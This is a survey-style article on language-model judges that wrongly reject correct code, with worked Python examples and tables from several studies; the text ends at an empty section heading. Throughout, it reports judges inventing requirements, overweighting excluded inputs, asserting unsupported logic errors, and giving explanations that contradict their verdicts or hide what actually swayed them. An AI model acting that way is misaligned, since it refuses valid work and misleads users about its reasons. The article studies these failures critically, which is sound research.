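# False rejection of correct but unconventional code by language-model judges

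## What does it mean for a judge to reject correct code?

A language-model judge is a large language model used to check whether a program is correct. It receives the program and a description of what the program should do. It often decides by reading alone, without running the program or its tests, a practice known as execution-free judging. The judge may approve a program that has a bug, or it may reject one that works. The second error is called false rejection, and the concern is that judges make it more often when a working program uses an unexpected algorithm, a strange style, very few characters, or a language that few people write.

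### Reading a program instead of running it

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, a review of 42 studies that use language models as judges in software engineering, define the judge as a function, which in plain words is:

$$\text{judge}(\text{type}, \text{criteria}, \text{item}, \text{reference}) \to (\text{result}, \text{explanation}, \text{feedback})$$

The type of evaluation determines whether the judge scores one item, compares two, or ranks several. The reference, explanation, and feedback are all optional. A reference could be a known correct program for the same task. False rejection concerns the case where the judge evaluates a single program for correctness alone, usually without a reference, and gives a verdict of correct or wrong.

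A judge can be set up with a few lines of prompt. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave each model a requirement and a Python function, asked "Does the code meet the requirement?" and allowed only yes or no. A fuller version of their prompt also required an explanation and, if the answer was no, a repaired program. In *RTLReviewBench*, which tests judges on code in the hardware description language Verilog, Mahmud (2026) asked for a verdict (correct, buggy or abstain), a confidence and a short reason. A model may trace an example input in writing before it answers, but it doesn't run the code, so it can make mistakes in the trace.

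People use language models to judge code, rather than just running it, because they often have nothing to test it against. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) treats as the general case a user who has a description in ordinary language and one model-written program, but no tests, examples or user feedback. The user could make up a few tests for a short textbook function, but a non-expert frequently can't do so for the longer code that people ask for in practice. Models can write tests on request, but they tend to produce some that are wrong or incomplete.

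Designing a thorough test suite and setting up an environment to run it in also take a lot of human effort, as He and colleagues point out. *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on a collection of 24,000 problems with verified tests. It also describes two synthetic collections of 418,000 and 447,000 problems, but these lack known correct solutions, which makes it hard to write tests that reach the corner cases.

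Judging code by reading it also avoids the work of running it. In chip design, simulation and formal checks are resource-intensive, and a reviewer who only reads the code needs no testbench, the harness that feeds a circuit its test inputs. Zhu and colleagues trained a model that scores programs by reading them, mainly to supply the reward in training. They report that it picked the best of several candidates about as well as test-running methods, with a tenth of the delay. Running untrusted code is also risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a short function that runs a candidate program against tests, with a warning in its comments that a production version needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits, network isolation and a security review.

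### Correct according to what?

A program is correct only relative to a specification. The systematic review *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) defines a specification as an explicit description of the intended behaviour that a person could inspect, such as a requirement or the comment at the top of a function. An instruction like "decide whether this output is correct" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't describe the intended behaviour.

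The following specification will serve as an example throughout: *given a list of non-negative integers in which one value fills more than half of the places, return that value.* For [3, 3, 4] the answer is 3, and for [3, 4, 4] it is 4. In [1, 2, 4] no value fills more than half of the places, so the specification excludes that list and a correct program may do anything with it. Most programmers would count:

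```python
def majority(a):
    counts = {}
    for x in a:
        counts[x] = counts.get(x, 0) + 1
        if 2 * counts[x] > len(a):
            return x
```

To check this function against the specification, a tester needs a way of knowing the right answers, called an oracle. Mughal and Bilal explain the idea with a function that reports leap years. If it returns false for 1900, a tester needs something outside the function to confirm that 1900 was not a leap year, since it is divisible by 100 but not by 400. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of effort. This is known as the oracle problem. In experiments on judges, the oracle is usually a test suite, a simulator, or a reference solution, which is a program already accepted as correct.

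Oracles make mistakes too, and their mistakes turn up in the error rates of judges. Here is another function for the same task:

```python
def majority(a):
    return sorted(a)[len(a)//2 - 1]
```

The idea is sound, because a value that fills more than half of a sorted list must cover the middle. But the function looks one place too low, so for [3, 4, 4] it returns 3 instead of 4. The bug shows only when the list has an odd length of at least three and the majority value is the largest in the list and has the smallest possible majority. The function would pass a test suite made up of [3, 3, 4], [5] and [2, 2, 2, 9]. An experimenter who trusted that suite would label the function correct and count a judge's accurate objection as a false rejection.

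Mahmud found that tests can also fail correct hardware code. Six of 120 modules labelled buggy computed the same thing as the reference, but had failed their testbenches because of how the simulator handles time and initial values. Judges were right to accept these six modules, which had accounted for half of all the apparent missed bugs, and Mahmud dropped them from the main results. Time limits can also fail working code. The test-running function in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* allows three seconds by default and gives slower programs a score of zero, the same as broken ones. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's reference solution may follow only one of several behaviours that a loosely worded requirement permits.

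### A correct program that looks wrong

The majority task has another solution, one that never counts whole values. It looks at the numbers in binary and takes a vote on each bit:

```python
def majority(a):
    result = 0
    for b in range(max(a).bit_length()):
        ones = sum((x >> b) & 1 for x in a)
        if 2 * ones > len(a):
            result |= 1 << b
    return result
```

In binary, [3, 3, 4] is 011, 011, 100. The lowest and middle bits are each 1 in two of the three numbers, so both are 1 in the result. The highest bit is 1 in only one number, so it is 0 in the result. That gives 011, which is 3.

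Cormode and Muthukrishnan prove in *What's Hot and What's Not* (2003) that the bitwise method works. If you divide a list into two groups in any way that keeps equal values together, the group containing the majority value always holds more than half of the items. Splitting the list by a single bit keeps equal values together, so the items in the larger group share that bit with the majority value, and repeating this for every bit gives the whole number. They chose this method because they wanted to track the majority item in a database whose entries are added and deleted. It needs one counter per bit plus a running total, while the ordinary method may need a counter for every distinct value.

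A programmer fond of short code could squeeze the same algorithm into one line:

```python
majority=lambda a:sum((2*sum(x>>b&1 for x in a)>len(a))<<b for b in range(max(a).bit_length()))
```

Now suppose a judge turns down the bitwise version on the ground that it can return a value that is not in the list. The statement is true. For [1, 2, 4] each bit is 1 in only one of the three numbers, every vote fails, and the function returns 0. The verdict is still wrong, because the specification excludes [1, 2, 4]. The outputs side by side show how poor a guide the objection is:

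| Program | [3, 3, 4] | [3, 4, 4] | [1, 2, 4] (excluded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 3 | 4 | None |
| Bitwise, long or one-line | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Sorting, one place too low | 3 | **3** | 1 |

On the excluded list, the counting version returns nothing, so its answer isn't in the list either. Only the buggy program returns a value from the list.

This case is constructed, so it isn't evidence that any particular judge makes the mistake, but experimenters have recorded similar reasoning. Jin and Chen sort the reasons that models give for rejecting correct code, and two of their categories fit: "Added Requirement", where the model imposes a constraint that the requirement doesn't contain, and "Overthink Edge", where it gives too much weight to extreme or unspecified inputs. Mughal and Bilal describe a judge as a mechanism for reaching a verdict. The verdict's authority has to come from somewhere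 else, either a specification or the model's own unstated knowledge. A judge that requires an answer for [1, 2, 4] has stopped relying on the specification and is using its own idea of what such functions normally do.

The same objection would be right if the specification also said "return None if no value qualifies", because the bitwise version would then have a bug and the counting version would not. A second pass over the list to count how often the candidate occurs would fix the bug.

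### What makes code unconventional

Unconventional code meets its specification but differs from the usual solution. It comes in four kinds, which need separate treatment because a judge might wrongly reject one kind but not another.

- **Unusual algorithm.** The program reaches the answer by a different method, as the bitwise vote does.
- **Non-idiomatic style.** The method is the usual one, but the program doesn't look the way practised programmers would write it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, produced such code on purpose by replacing variable names with random letters and by inserting functions that the program never calls.
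- **Terse or obfuscated form.** The one-line version above is terse. Obfuscated code is code that someone has rewritten to hide how it works.
- **Uncommon language.** The counting solution would be perfectly ordinary in Python and could still be unfamiliar to a model in a language of which it saw little during training.

These kinds can overlap. The one-line program combines an unusual algorithm with a terse form, so a judge's rejection of it wouldn't show which of the two caused the rejection. To separate them, an experiment has to change one thing at a time. What counts as conventional also depends on the field. Hardware engineers who protect a signal by keeping three copies of it routinely vote bit by bit, so the bitwise version would look normal to them.

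### Two error rates and a gap

Two rates describe how a judge errs:

$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{\text{correct programs that the judge calls wrong}}{\text{all correct programs judged}}$$

$$\text{false acceptance rate} = \frac{\text{buggy programs that the judge calls correct}}{\text{all buggy programs judged}}$$

The bug detection rate is one minus the false acceptance rate. Neither it nor the false rejection rate means much alone, since a judge that rejects every program detects every bug. Mahmud therefore uses matched pairs, as do Jin and Chen. For each specification, the judge sees a correct program and a buggy one, separately. Where a judge may abstain, as in Mahmud's set-up, abstaining on correct code lowers its accuracy but doesn't count as a false rejection.

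Neither rate accounts for how common bugs are, which matters to anyone acting on the verdicts. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct programs and 97% of buggy ones. In a batch of 1,000 programs, 900 of them correct, it will reject 90 correct programs and 97 buggy ones, so nearly half of its rejections are false. Measured false rejection rates vary widely between judges, from 2% to 59% of correct modules among the twelve configurations that Mahmud tested.

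Papers use conflicting names for these errors. Jin and Chen treat "correct" as the positive class, so for them rejecting a working program is a false negative. Software testers commonly do the reverse. In *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026), a false positive is a passed test that the oracle reports as failed, and a false negative is a failed test that it reports as passed. Mahmud also treats "buggy" as the positive class. From here on, false rejection means that a judge called a correct program wrong, whatever term the source uses.

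The worry about odd-looking code needs one more quantity, the rejection gap:

$$\text{rejection gap} = \text{FRR}_{\text{unconventional}} - \text{FRR}_{\text{conventional}}$$

The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of correct programs that a judge rejects. The gap is the FRR for unconventional solutions minus the FRR for conventional solutions to the same tasks. If a judge rejects 10 of 100 correct conventional solutions and 25 of 100 correct unconventional solutions to the same 100 problems, the gap is 15 percentage points. Using different tasks for the two groups would make the gap misleading, because unusual solutions may cluster on hard problems, where judges could err more anyway.

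Most published false rejection rates can't be used to calculate the rejection gap between unconventional and conventional correct code. Jin and Chen, and separately Mahmud, tested only one correct program per task, the benchmark's own reference solution, so their figures mainly reflect how often judges reject conventional code. Moon and colleagues come closer to measuring the gap for differences in style, because they showed the judge the same program in its original and altered forms. If the judge can only label a program correct or wrong, a five-point fall in its accuracy on correct programs after such a change is a rejection gap of five points.

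They also call a superficial change a negative bias when it makes the judge more likely to answer "incorrect" whether or not the program works. Such a change raises both false rejection and bug detection. A judge that is merely warier of strange code would show that pattern, while a judge that can't follow the code might reject more working programs without catching more bugs. To tell the two apart, we need to test them on buggy unconventional programs as well as correct ones.

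## How often do judges reject code that works, and what reasons do they give?

Jin and Chen had five models judge programs for more than 700 small Python tasks, with one correct and one buggy program per task. In their main results, the models rejected between 22.5% and 91.9% of the correct programs, depending on the model, the benchmark and the prompt. All the correct programs were conventional reference solutions, so these rates don't include any extra penalty for unconventional code.

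### Error rates under three prompts

The tasks came from three public benchmarks: HumanEval (164 short functions with written descriptions), MBPP (just over 500 basic exercises) and QuixBugs (40 classic algorithms, each with a known defect and its correction). Jin and Chen took buggy versions of the HumanEval functions from an existing set with deliberately inserted bugs. They made faulty MBPP solutions by joining buggy openings from another collection to the rest of the correct solution. The judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two smaller models with public weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B, all released in 2024 or 2025.

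Each model judged every program under three prompts. The first required only a yes or no, the second required a verdict followed by a short explanation, and the third and longest required an explanation and a repair after a "no". The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected on the two larger benchmarks.

| Judge | Benchmark | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
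|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 or 70.7 |
| | MBPP | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 or 88.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 or 46.0 |
| | MBPP | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 or 61.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 or 25.0 |
| | MBPP | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 or 30.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 or 82.3 |
| | MBPP | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 or 90.8 |
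| Mistral Small | HumanEval | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 or 50.0 |
| | MBPP | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 or 74.1 |

Even when asked only for a yes or no, the three commercial models rejected about a quarter of the correct HumanEval programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, did no better than GPT-4o on HumanEval, and it rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs. The judges accepted buggy programs far less often. With the same prompt, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy HumanEval programs and 3.7% of the buggy MBPP ones. QuixBugs was harder, and Mistral accepted 40% of its buggy programs, although the set has only 40, so each program changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

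GPT-4o was the model most affected by having to explain its judgments. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted no buggy programs but wrongly rejected about 380 correct ones. The repair prompt raised false rejections to 451, although the explanation prompt had left almost no accepted bugs to eliminate. (Jin and Chen report the fall from 19 to 0 and the rise from 184 to 451 in one sentence, which makes both look like the effect of the explanation, but the percentages show that 451 belongs to the repair prompt.)

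Requiring an explanation did not make every judge stricter. Llama followed GPT-4o's pattern, but Gemini hardly changed. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs, while the share of buggy HumanEval programs it accepted rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

The last column has two figures because the paper reports two sets of results. The left-hand figures are the main results, and the right-hand ones are the baseline for a later experiment in which Jin and Chen filtered the verdicts by running the model's proposed repair. They built that filter into the judging process instead of applying it to stored verdicts, so the judges probably answered afresh, and they note that model services can vary a little between runs even at the most deterministic setting. The baseline table also lists Mistral Small 3.2, while the rest of the paper lists 3.1. The two sets differ by less than 3 points for GPT-4o, but by 9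 or 10 for Claude and Gemini on HumanEval. In the main results, Gemini rejects more correct code with the repair prompt than with the yes/no prompt, but in the second set it rejects less. The effect of the repair prompt is solid for GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral, small for Claude on MBPP, and doubtful for Gemini.

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, ASE, November 2025) had already reported this pattern in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same three benchmarks. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs with a yes/no prompt, 78.0% when asked for an explanation and 89.0% when asked for a repair. The paper tested only correct programs, so it could not show whether the strictest judges also caught more bugs.

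The yes/no figure is 21 points higher than the same model's 26.2% in the 2026 paper. Gemini's HumanEval figure also fell, from 40.9% to 25.6%. On MBPP and QuixBugs, both models' yes/no figures differ by no more than 3 points between the two papers. A change in the models would probably have shown up on all three benchmarks, so the HumanEval material is the more likely cause. In 2026 Jin and Chen took it from a repackaged edition that includes each function's declaration, and they assembled complete programs from it. If so, presenting the same functions differently can change the false rejection rate by 15 to 20 points, which is as large as many of the effects that researchers in this area want to measure.

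### What the judges claim is wrong

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that judges gave for rejecting working code, putting each in one category. A program could have up to ten explanations because five models judged it under two prompts that required them, and models that rejected more programs contributed more explanations. Four categories cover 87.2% of the total. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each for the task from the previous section, finding the value that fills more than half of a list.

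| Claimed fault | Share | What a judge might say about a correct majority function |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "It does not find the majority value", with no list on which it fails |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | It must return None when no value has a majority |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | The comparison should be ≥ instead of > |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | It must return the most frequent value, majority or not |

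The remaining eight categories, which include complaints about speed, readability, rounding, and crashes that the code gives no evidence of, account for 12.8%. The same four categories lead for every model, though their proportions differ somewhat. Llama produced the most invented requirements (217), GPT-4o often argued about boundaries (169 cases), and Gemini gave the fewest explanations in each of the four.

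Claimed logic errors, the largest category, make up nearly half of the explanations and are the least informative. Jin and Chen define them as broad assertions that the algorithm is wrong or lacks steps, often without a counterexample that anyone could check. A reader can compare an invented requirement with the specification and settle a claimed boundary error by running one input, but can't test a statement like "The logic is incorrect." A judge would probably also write this if it couldn't follow an unusual method, so the category could hide cases where judges rejected code because it was unconventional. The reference solutions contained little unusual code, but the category would be a poor way to detect such cases elsewhere.

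Some explanations don't support the verdicts they come with. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o label each verdict and its explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear. It labeled 63 of its own answers contradictory or unclear, about 2% of the roughly 2,900 it gave under the two longer prompts, compared with 313 of Gemini's, about 11%. Of GPT-4o's 61 contradictions, 93% were rejections with explanations that read like approval, while 88% of Gemini's 147 were acceptances that listed defects. These counts rely on GPT-4o's judgment, including of its own answers, and Jin and Chen report no human check of them.

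They also used GPT-4o to compare the judges' explanations for rightly rejecting buggy programs with the known faults. The explanations described the symptom correctly in at least 91% of cases for every model and benchmark, usually by saying that the function would return a wrong result. They matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, but this measure may be stricter than it looks. In the paper's example, a function that counts digits stops its loop when the number reaches 12. The judge quoted the faulty loop condition and worked out what would go wrong with 12345, which would have been enough for a programmer to find the bug. The explanation still counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic, while the label classed it as the use of a wrong value.

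### Does the rarity of style complaints mean that style doesn't matter?

Jin and Chen conclude from the categories that false rejection comes mainly from unsupported claims about how the code behaves, not simply from enforcing style. This accurately describes the reasons judges write, but it doesn't show that a program's style has no influence on the verdict.

This is partly because the repair prompt told the models to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, which discouraged some style complaints. The programs were also benchmark reference solutions, which seldom contain much that a reader would object to. Because their style hardly varied, the experiment can't show how the models respond to code with more varied style.

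The order of the answer is another reason to be cautious about the explanations. In both longer prompts the verdict came before the explanation. A model generates text from left to right, so it had already answered "no" when it began giving reasons. The explanation may still reflect something the model detected while reading the code, but it may also be a plausible defence of a verdict that had other causes. GPT-4o's rejections with approving explanations are at least consistent with the stated reasons differing from the actual causes of the verdict.

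Experiments outside programming have tested whether judges' stated reasons match the causes of their choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two texts and give a reason. They labelled each text, for instance dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the texts, so any systematic change of choice came from the labels. With the dates swapped, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 percentage points on answers to factual questions, and Claude 3 Haiku's shifted by 71 points on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates in its reasons. Labels attributing a text to a human or a language model also changed choices, and the judges acknowledged these labels in at most 2% of their reasons.

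*The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that labels for date and authorship shifted judges' verdicts, and that the judges' reasons did not mention these labels. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Kumar (2026) found that judges of 1,000 summaries fitted their explanations to irrelevant labels. His remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, made judges markedly less sensitive to such labels, which suggests that the order in which a judge gives evidence and verdict may matter.

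These judges chose between two texts, which is a different task from ruling on one program, and none of the texts was code. A judge can also leave a label out of its reasons more easily than a feature of the program itself, which it could openly criticise. On the factual questions, Gemma 3 did mention the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, though their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. So the results don't show that style drives rejections of code without being mentioned, but they do undermine the inference that style rarely matters because judges rarely mention it. A direct test is to change a program's style without changing its behaviour and see whether the verdict changes, as Moon and colleagues did.

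### How far to trust the labels

The labels Jin and Chen used could be affected by both weaknesses from the previous section, loose requirements and thin test suites. Jin and Chen consider thin tests a particular problem for QuixBugs.

All five judges rejected more correct programs on MBPP than on HumanEval under every prompt, possibly because MBPP's requirements are vaguer. An MBPP requirement is usually a single sentence, while HumanEval's descriptions tend to include worked examples. Difficulty is an unlikely reason, since MBPP's exercises are basic. Jin and Chen classified about a quarter of the judges' explanations as added requirements or misread specifications, and some of these may be fair readings of vague text.

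Bad labels can't explain the effect of the prompts, though. GPT-4o judged the same 164 correct HumanEval programs, with the same labels, each time, but it rejected 43 under one prompt and about 96 to 120 under others. Mislabelled or ambiguous programs could account for some of the 43 rejections, but hardly for the increase of up to 77.

A stricter test suite gives a useful comparison. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, collected 2,464 model-written solutions to the HumanEval problems and labelled them with HumanEval+, a version of the benchmark with a hardened test suite. This gave 1,560 correct and 904 wrong programs, with several solutions to the same problem. They then showed models the description and one solution and asked for a yes or no. They report F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error:

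$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct programs accepted}}{2 \times \text{correct programs accepted} + \text{bugs accepted} + \text{correct programs rejected}}$$

Chen and colleagues summarise the judges' scores as 0.74 to 0.90 and describe judging as strong, which overstates how well the weaker models did. A judge that accepted every program would score 3,120/4,024, or 0.775, which is higher than Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (0.763) or 14 billion (0.742). The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.895. Even if all its mistakes were false rejections, it rejected at most about 19% of the correct programs. By comparison, the lowest HumanEval rate in Jin and Chen's main results is 23.2%.

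Better labels may have helped. The source of the programs may have helped too, because smaller models from the same Qwen2.5 family as the judge wrote the solutions, and a judge may find code from related models easy to follow. The solutions varied the way samples from many models do, but nobody selected them for being unconventional.

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also asked the models to write test suites from the description alone, then ran the correct solutions through them. The suites written by the four Qwen models accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. Of one model's 164 suites, 70% ran normally but expected a wrong answer from the known correct program. The researchers then replaced every wrong expected value with the right one. All the suites that still failed required the function to raise an error on inputs the description never mentions. An experimenter who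 used such suites to label programs would mark most correct ones as buggy and then credit a judge for rejecting them.

The invented rules also help explain why judges reject working code. Models add requirements that nobody stated, and when those requirements are in a test suite, they directly cause the rejection. For example, a program fails because a test demands an error message. When a judge gives a written explanation instead, a reader has to guess whether the complaint produced the verdict.

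### Judges that accept too readily

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found that most judges made the opposite error, accepting invalid feedback about code. Fourteen models wrote line-by-line feedback on 366 buggy programs that high-school students had written for 69 Python assignments. The same fourteen models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

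Of the fourteen judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also rejected the most valid feedback (16.2%). More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all fourteen judges.

Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy hides how poorly the judge catches it. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and catches 25% of the invalid ones is right about 91% of the time, while one that accepts everything is right 92.5% of the time. The imbalance can't have caused this weakness, because each rate is measured within its own class and the judge can't tell from the data how many of the other items are valid.

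GPT-4o took part in both studies, so the models alone are unlikely to explain the reversal. The two settings differed in almost everything else:

| | Jin and Chen | Jain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Item under judgment | A whole program | A comment on a program known to be buggy |
| Material for the judge | Requirement and code | Requirement, buggy code, repaired code and test results |
| Stated source | None | A teaching assistant |
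| Order of the answer | Verdict, then any explanation | Analysis, then verdict |
| Work after a "no" | Explanation and repair, in the longest prompt | Nothing extra |
| Items that are in fact right | Half | About 92% |
| Main error | Rejects working code | Accepts invalid feedback |

Several features of the Singapore prompt could have encouraged acceptance. It presented the feedback as the work of a teaching assistant, who normally knows more than the student, although it warned that the feedback might be invalid. The failing tests confirmed that the student had made a mistake, so a comment alleging one was already partly believable. In the prompt's worked example, the comment was rated "valid". The scoring was also generous, because the experts counted redundant comments and general suggestions for better code as valid. Since all of these were present at once, the study can't show which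 of them mattered, if any.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models judged whether code was vulnerable when the code stayed the same and one part of the surrounding text changed at a time. The text described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. It presented the task as either a routine check or a search for threats, and an earlier report called the code either safe or vulnerable. On average, the wording of the task moved the verdicts most, by 33.2% between the reassuring and alarming versions, compared with 23.5% for the earlier report and 18.4% for the author.

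Alarming text generally made the models flag more vulnerable code and also more safe code, by nearly the same amount. Precision, the share of flagged code that was vulnerable, stayed almost flat, so the models flagged more code without getting better at finding faults. When a model changed its verdict from safe to vulnerable, it often failed to identify the actual vulnerability. Some models responded unexpectedly, giving more weight to the junior developer than to the expert or going against the earlier report.

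Checking code for vulnerabilities is different from checking whether it meets its specification, so applying the vulnerability findings to correctness is an analogy. It fits both studies fairly well. Jin and Chen's longest prompt resembles the alarming wording, since it cast the model as a senior engineer specialising in code review and set out in advance what to do about a fault. The Singapore prompt surrounded the feedback with reassurance. If the analogy holds, a false rejection rate depends on both the model and its prompt, and a rate measured in one setting is a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

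Shahriar and colleagues also found that context swayed the models 1.3 to 2 times as much on vulnerabilities that require reasoning about what the code does as on those with a recognisable surface pattern. Unconventional code tends to lack familiar patterns, so a judge may rely more on the wording of its prompt when assessing it. A fault-finding prompt could therefore widen the gap in rejection rates between unconventional and conventional code, as well as raise the overall rate. This is a guess based on a related task, and testing it would require judging the same unusual programs under both kinds of prompt.

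## Do odd names, comments, short forms or obfuscation make rejection more likely?

In a March 2026 study in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference, Moon and colleagues changed the look of programs that people had submitted to coding contests, without changing what the programs did. When they replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, the judges usually became more willing to accept the program, whether or not it worked. Comments that cast doubt on the code made the judges much less willing to accept it. Nobody seems to have asked judges whether heavily obfuscated or very short programs are correct, so the evidence on those comes from experiments that test whether models can follow the code at all.

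### Six changes to 2,000 contest programs

Moon and colleagues took their programs from CodeNet, a public collection of contest submissions. They used only problems from the AtCoder Beginner Contest, to keep the difficulty roughly even. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go they chose 200 problems, with one correct and one incorrect submission per problem. Every incorrect submission had failed by giving a wrong answer, so none contained a compiler error that would have given it away. The researchers removed the original comments and then made six altered versions of each program:

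| Change | What it added or replaced |
|---|---|
| Random names | Every variable and parameter name became a string of 24 random letters |
| Unused function | A working function from a solution to another problem, which the program never calls |
| "Correct code" | A comment with those two words at the top |
| Expert author | A comment saying that a skilled programmer wrote the code and guarantees it |
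| Novice author | A comment saying that a beginner wrote the code and it may be wrong |
| Misdescription | Two or three comments, written by a language model, that describe the program wrongly |

The six judges were released in 2024 or early 2025. Each received the task description and one program, with no tests or reference solution, and had to reason through the code before answering "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected, averaged over the five languages. It leaves out the expert comment, which had little effect.

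| Judge | Original | Random names | Unused function | Novice author | Misdescription | "Correct code" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.5 | 13.8 | 17.9 | 18.7 | 38.0 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.3 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 23.4 | 35.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 46.3 | 51.5 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.4 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 74.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.2 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 70.5 | 81.9 | 45.1 |
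| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.1 | 77.8 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 95.5 | 45.9 |

GPT-4o rejected about one in seven of the unaltered correct programs, while the smallest Llama model rejected four in five. No change to names or padding moved any judge's average by more than about five points, so the choice of judge mattered far more than how the code looked.

GPT-4o was also much more lenient in Moon and colleagues' experiments than in Jin and Chen's, where it rejected most correct programs when it had to explain its verdict. Moon and colleagues asked for the reasoning before the verdict instead of after it, but they also used different programs, so the order may not explain the difference.

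### Unreadable names

Moon and colleagues report that random names made judges more accepting in 80% of cases. Each case is one judge in one language on either the correct or the buggy programs, so the figure combines fewer false rejections with more missed bugs. On the correct programs, acceptance rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of judge and language, fell in seven, and stayed level in one. On the buggy programs, the judges caught fewer bugs in 27 of the 30 combinations.

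Averaged over all 30 combinations, the judges' rejection rate for correct programs fell by 1.9 points after the code was given unreadable names, but the share of bugs they missed rose by 4.9 points. Most of the fall in rejections came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 70B hardly changed on correct programs, although GPT-4o's bug detection rate fell by 4.5 points. The clearest exception was Llama 8B in Go, where acceptance of correct programs fell from 26.9% to 15.6%. Each combination includes only 200 correct programs, so a change of one point means two programs.

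Many individual verdicts can reverse even when the average change is small. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), even the best judge changed its verdict on 21% of Java programs and 36% of Python programs after a rewrite that preserved behaviour.

Moon and colleagues suggest that unreadable names may help a program because judges treat long names as a sign of sophistication. One of their examples points to a simpler explanation, that judges lose track of the bug. The task starts with a single wall socket and asks for the smallest number of power strips, each with A sockets, that will provide at least B sockets. The buggy program prints 0 whenever B is smaller than A. If A is 4 and B is 3, it prints 0, although one strip is needed. With the original names, the judge's response stated that the answer in this case should be 1. With the random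 names, its response stated that the first strip was sufficient and that the program was therefore right to print 0. Both responses reached the faulty line and described what it does.

The researchers then varied the length of the random names from 1 to 48 letters, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and only Python. One-letter names made the judge harsher than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

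The one-letter result is the closest thing to a measurement on terse code, since people who compete to write the shortest program use one-letter names almost everywhere. It is consistent with the worry that terse code attracts false rejection, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one judge and one language, and the programs kept their ordinary layout apart from the shorter names. Adding a second random letter also reversed the effect, which readability alone can't explain because `qz` is no easier to understand than `q`. The reversal may be due to chance.

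### Padding

Adding one unused function to correct programs had no consistent effect across judges. In all five languages, GPT-4o rejected more of these programs and Gemini rejected fewer.

Moon and colleagues followed this up by adding more functions to the Python programs, again with Gemini as the only judge:

| Unused functions | Average length of correct programs (characters) | Correct programs accepted | Buggy programs caught |
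|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 327 | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 558 | 81.6% | 56.8% |
| 2 | 579 | 82.8% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 981 | 85.0% | 49.8% |
| 6 | 1,463 | 88.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 1,938 | 89.3% | 46.7% |

Adding eight functions that do nothing made a program six times as long and cut the judge's false rejection rate from 20.3% to 10.7%, but the judge then caught fewer than half of the buggy programs. Moon and colleagues connect this with length bias, the tendency of language-model judges to prefer longer texts. If judges favor length itself, short programs would be at a disadvantage, which again suggests that judges treat terse code more harshly. But the researchers did not test shortened programs, and they used a judge that had already become more lenient when one unused function was added. GPT-4o rejected more programs after that change, and nobody has reported how it responds to eight unused functions.

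Adding a single useless function produced another pattern, which the paper doesn't discuss. Five of the six judges showed their largest fall in acceptance of correct programs in Python, and Gemini showed its smallest rise there. The added function was 64% as long as the average program in Python, compared with about 20% in the other four languages. Judges may grow suspicious when a large part of a short program has nothing to do with the task. This can't be the full explanation, because Gemini became steadily more lenient towards Python programs as the number of useless functions increased.

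### Comments that accuse the code

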